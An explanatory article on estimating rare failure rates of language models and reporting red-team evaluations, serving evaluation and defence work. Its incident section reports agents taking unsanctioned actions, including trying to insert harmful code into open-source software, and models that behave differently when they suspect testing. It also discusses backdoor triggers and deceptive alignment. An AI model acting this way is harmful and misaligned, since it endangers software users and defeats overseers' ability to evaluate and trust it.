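For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports no confirmed instances of research sabotage in four models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested. A reader also needs to know how often the tests would catch a model that sabotages research before concluding that these models would rarely do so in deployment.

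### Frequency and severity

Suppose model A gives a mildly harmful answer, with a score of 0.2, to 1 per cent of prompts. Model B gives a disastrous answer, with a score of 1, to one prompt in a million. In a random sample of 10,000 prompts, A fails about 100 times, while B has only a 1 per cent chance of failing even once. A's average score is 2,000 times B's, but B's highest score is five times A's. A random sample measures frequency well but can miss the most severe failure. A targeted search may find that failure, but finding it does not show how often it occurs, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

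Sampling can estimate a failure rate to within a fixed additive error with a modest number of draws, however large the model is. About 18,450 independent draws are enough to come within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, even for the networks in the hardness proofs.

If none of 10,000 draws fails, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000}=0.05,$$

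which gives about 3 in 10,000. In a billion uses, that would still allow up to 300,000 failures. In general, the limit after $n$ draws without a failure is about $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion draws.

Safety evaluations are usually far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the misgrading rate is about 1 in 930.

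Such a limit applies only to the distribution the evaluator sampled from. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the new versions more effective. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28 per cent. A low failure rate on one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings, which an attacker is free to use.

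### Estimating a rare rate to within a factor

An additive error of 3 in 10,000 is useless if the true rate is 1 in 10 million. An evaluator would then want an estimate within a factor of, say, two or ten, but computing such an estimate is NP-hard in general.

Estimating a failure rate to within a constant factor can be hard for the thresholded clause networks. On a random 0/1 input, such a network fails with probability equal to the share of assignments that satisfy its formula. An estimate within a constant factor of that probability must be zero if the formula is unsatisfiable and positive otherwise. A fast estimator would therefore solve 3SAT, and a fast randomized one that is usually right would imply NP ⊆ BPP.

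This difficulty arises when the evaluator does not know where the failures are; rarity alone does not cause it. Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt contains at least one of 50 known triggers, each a set of particular tokens at particular positions. The evaluator can calculate the probability of each trigger, generate prompts that contain them, and correct for prompts that contain several. Richard Karp and Michael Luby showed in 1983 that a method of this kind quickly estimates such failure rates to within any fixed percentage, however rare the triggers are.

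Estimating how often a model fails is sometimes easier than finding a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, each code has a probability of about $2^{-256}$. The estimate depends on that assumption about the hash function and would be wrong if someone had built in an exception.

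### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that gets ten refusals in a row may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced.

They found that the highest elicitation probability grows regularly with the number of prompts. If we write it as $10^{-k}$, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $k$ by roughly the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$, so $k$ falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The forecast for 10,000 prompts is then $k\approx2.67$, or about 0.2 per cent, and for 100,000 it is about 1.7 per cent. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Extreme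 value theory, the statistics of maxima, explains why many distributions follow such a trend.

The test used generated prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence in each case. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, the method forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by many orders of magnitude. Forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

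Small elicitation probabilities can also add up across many prompts. If 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.0003, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95 per cent.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the trend continues beyond the sample. It cannot forecast an isolated failure, such as one that only a password triggers, because that failure does not affect the probabilities of other prompts. Jones and colleagues note that searching for failures directly can turn up some that are too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it looks at the wrong kind of input.

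### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling estimates the rate of rare failures by sampling from a new distribution in which failures are common. The evaluator weights each sampled failure by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. If a tenth of the samples fail, and each failure was 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimated rate is $0.1\times10^{-5}=10^{-6}$. The estimate is right on average if the new distribution can produce every failure. But if it produces some kinds of failure very rarely, most estimates will be too low.

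Wu and Hilton tested this on three small transformers. They estimated the probability that a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, for tokens where this probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They knew the true values from about 4.3 billion samples, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Two methods used gradients to search for inputs that produce the token. Another method, which did no such search, split the model's internal activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial samples.

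The methods that searched for inputs were more accurate overall, but they work only if the search succeeds. On the same benchmark, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that these methods often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The method with artificial samples avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu instead estimated the failure rate using a series of thresholds, each closer to the failure. If a tenth of the samples pass each of seven thresholds, the failure rate is $10^{-7}$. Their method was usually the most accurate when underestimates and overestimates counted equally, but the method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

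Other work in 2026 extended importance sampling from single tokens to longer outputs.

| Source | How failures become more common | Rarest rates tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Adding a vector to the model's activations that makes refusals less likely | About $10^{-4}$ | Matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reversing the change that safety training made to token probabilities | About $10^{-5}$ | Within a factor of 3 in 37 of 41 cases |
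| Yang and colleagues | Retraining a copy of the model to favour the failure | $10^{-9}$ | Typically within a factor of 16 in 95% of repeated runs, for rates below $10^{-7}$ on GPT-2 |

Reichherzer and colleagues got their figure from a variant that measures how fast the failure rate falls as the amplification weakens, then extrapolates to the original model. They also applied ordinary importance sampling to the same outputs. In one coding task, the amplified model produced none of the programs that accounted for the original model's failures, and importance sampling gave about 1/77 of the true rate, while the extrapolation was 31 per cent too high. In another case, the extrapolation was five times too high and importance sampling was close to the true rate. If the two estimates disagree, at least one is unreliable.

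All three methods need the model's weights or its full token probabilities, and the tests used models much smaller than the leading chatbots. Yang and colleagues add that one cannot certify from the observed samples that the method has covered failures it has not yet seen. The NP-hardness result implies the same limit in general, since an estimate of zero may mean only that the method missed the failures.

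*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and regularly shifts the remaining budget towards unfinished outputs that seem more likely to end in failure.

For some networks, an evaluator can avoid sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, using averages, covariances and higher-order statistics. On random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events. The method relies on the weights being random, so it may not work on a trained language model.

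### Planting failures to measure recall

A search that finds nothing is more informative if we know how often the search finds failures that exist. Evaluators can measure this by planting failures in copies of the model and giving the copies to a red team that does not know what to look for. The share of planted failures that the team finds is its recall. If it finds 45 of 50, recall is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 78 to 97 per cent.

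Recall makes it possible to update a probability. Suppose the evaluator initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has a failure of a certain kind. If a search with 90 per cent recall finds nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8}\approx2.4\%.$$

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a particular kind of failure. If a search with 30 per cent recall finds no such failure, that probability falls only to about 15 per cent. The initial 20 per cent is a judgement, so different evaluators may reach different conclusions from the same search.

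The calculation also assumes that the planted failures are about as hard to find as the real ones. In the 2026 verification contest, the basic gradient attack found most ordinary failures but none of the SoundnessBench failures planted to escape such attacks. Evaluators should therefore plant several kinds of failure, including some that a rare trigger sets off and some that do not affect nearby inputs, and report recall for each kind.

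Comparing the findings of two independent red teams gives a rough estimate of the total number of failures without planting any. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Suppose one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all failures, there are 30 in total, and the two teams have found 25 of them. But if some failures are hard for both teams to find, the true number is higher.

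### Effort curves

An effort curve plots the highest score found, or the number of failures, against the number of queries or hours spent. In an example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was given 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 per cent of the requests had produced at least one answer that the judge classified as harmful. An evaluation that stopped after one answer per request would have missed most of these failures.

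With 10,000 answers per request, even a very accurate judge will wrongly flag some, so evaluators need to recheck the flagged answers before they interpret the end of the curve.

After $n$ independent draws in a purely random search, the next draw has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring worse than all the previous ones. Doubling the effort with another $n$ draws has a 1/2 chance of finding a worse score. These probabilities hold for any distribution of scores, assuming no ties, but they can't be used to estimate how much worse the new score would be.

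For other searches, a flat curve is weaker evidence. On the thresholded clause networks, the curve stays at zero until the search finds a satisfying assignment. The curve can also flatten because the search keeps finding the same kind of failure. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues report in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowdworkers with limited time concentrated on areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, which may have left harder areas untested. Running several searches with different methods and starting points can show whether a plateau comes from the method.

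### Known errors and unexpected ones

Evaluators can also build tests from errors that models already made. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) starts with questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had answered wrongly, and expands them into 544 prompts, grouped in families of four related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a family, the average fell to 85.8 per cent.

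Any test of consistency would produce part of this drop. If each answer has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, four answers are all right only about 89 per cent of the time. Because the test starts from known errors, its scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The errors do show where to search next, since 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. They can also be used to check a search method's recall, because a method that cannot rediscover errors of these kinds is unlikely to find similar new ones.

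Some of the most serious failures are found by accident. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software.

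The test measured hacking ability, so these actions were not part of its score. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and believed this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. A more thorough search of the intended tasks, using the intended score, could have missed these failures.

Once the institute knew about the attack, it could measure the behaviour. In October, AISI replayed the scenario with Mythos 5 and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested, so they could attack more often in real use than in the replays.

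A replay measures how often a model attacks once the scenario has arisen. Estimating the overall attack rate also requires knowing how often such scenarios occur. If one task in 100,000 led to such a scenario and the model attacked in a fifth of those cases, it would attack twice per million tasks.

### Does hardness protect users?

Attackers face the same computational limits as evaluators, so in some cases a failure that is too hard for a red team to find is also too hard to exploit. For example, if a model fails only when a prompt contains a random 256-bit password, and no copy of the password remains, nobody is likely to trigger the failure.

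NP-hardness does not protect a particular model from attackers. It shows that every fast search misses the near-worst failures on some networks, but a given model's failures may still be easy to find. An attacker also needs only one sufficiently harmful failure, which need not be close to the worst.

Hardness does not protect users from failures that occur in ordinary use, because users can run into these failures without searching for them. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 100,000. A red team that samples 10,000 prompts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure, but a billion uses across all users produce about 10,000 failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about events that nobody observed during development.

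Someone who planted a backdoor does not need to search either, because they already have the key. Other attackers may have more computing power, time or skill than the red team. With the same failure rate, a million random attempts are almost certain to succeed. A red team usually has to finish before release, while attackers can continue for as long as the model is available, share what they find and use search methods developed after the evaluation. If the developer has published the weights, attackers can also use gradients, and the developer cannot fix the copies they hold.

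The model may also be able to detect the situation that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model checks for signs of whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. Such a model could behave well until it receives detailed news of events after its release. It may detect this trigger easily even if the evaluator cannot produce a convincing imitation in advance. As in NP-hard problems, checking is easier than finding, and the model only has to check for the trigger, which occurs in deployment without anyone having to find it, while the evaluator has to find it beforehand.

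Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution so broad that every possible deployment input has at least a small probability, then estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour under that distribution. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident. The probability could also be far below $10^{-9}$, the lowest that Wu and Hilton tested.

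### What to report

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found no common standard for reporting them. The organisers of only half the exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for such exercises, including which version of the model the team tested, what access and computing power the team had, and how much time it spent.

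The limits on search make some of these details essential, along with a few others. The entries below are for an imaginary evaluation.

| Item | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | English prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, no images or tools | The results cover no other inputs |
| Failure score | Probability of a harmful answer; people confirmed 490 of 500 flagged answers | Defines zero and shows how often the judge raises false alarms |
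| Access | Queries and token probabilities, no weights | Shows which attackers could do more |
| Budget | 200,000 queries and 300 hours of staff time | Allows comparison with what users and attackers will try |
| Stopping rule | Number of queries fixed in advance | Affects any estimate of a failure rate |
| Recall on planted failures | 45 of 50 found, with results for each type | Shows how much to infer from finding nothing |
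| Certified bound | None | Shows whether anything limits the score from above |

The budget is easier to interpret when the evaluator also reports the full effort curve. Reporting random samples separately from targeted searches lets readers calculate a failure rate from the random samples. The evaluator also needs to state the distribution of prompts for those samples.

The stopping rule can bias the estimated failure rate. If a team samples prompts until the first failure and estimates the rate as one divided by the number of prompts, it will overestimate the rate on average. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000.

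Retesting can make a passing result misleading. Suppose a developer tests each version of a model on 10,000 fresh prompts and retrains it whenever one fails. A version with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If retraining does not lower the rate, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 versions passes. Reporting only the successful test makes it look like much stronger evidence than it is, so the report should include the earlier rounds.

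A report should be equally precise about the scope of a certified bound. The bound may cover only a filter or a small set of changes to each prompt, while the red team tested the whole system. The ratio between the highest score the red team found and the bound is a proved approximation factor only if both apply to the same model, scoring method and allowed inputs.
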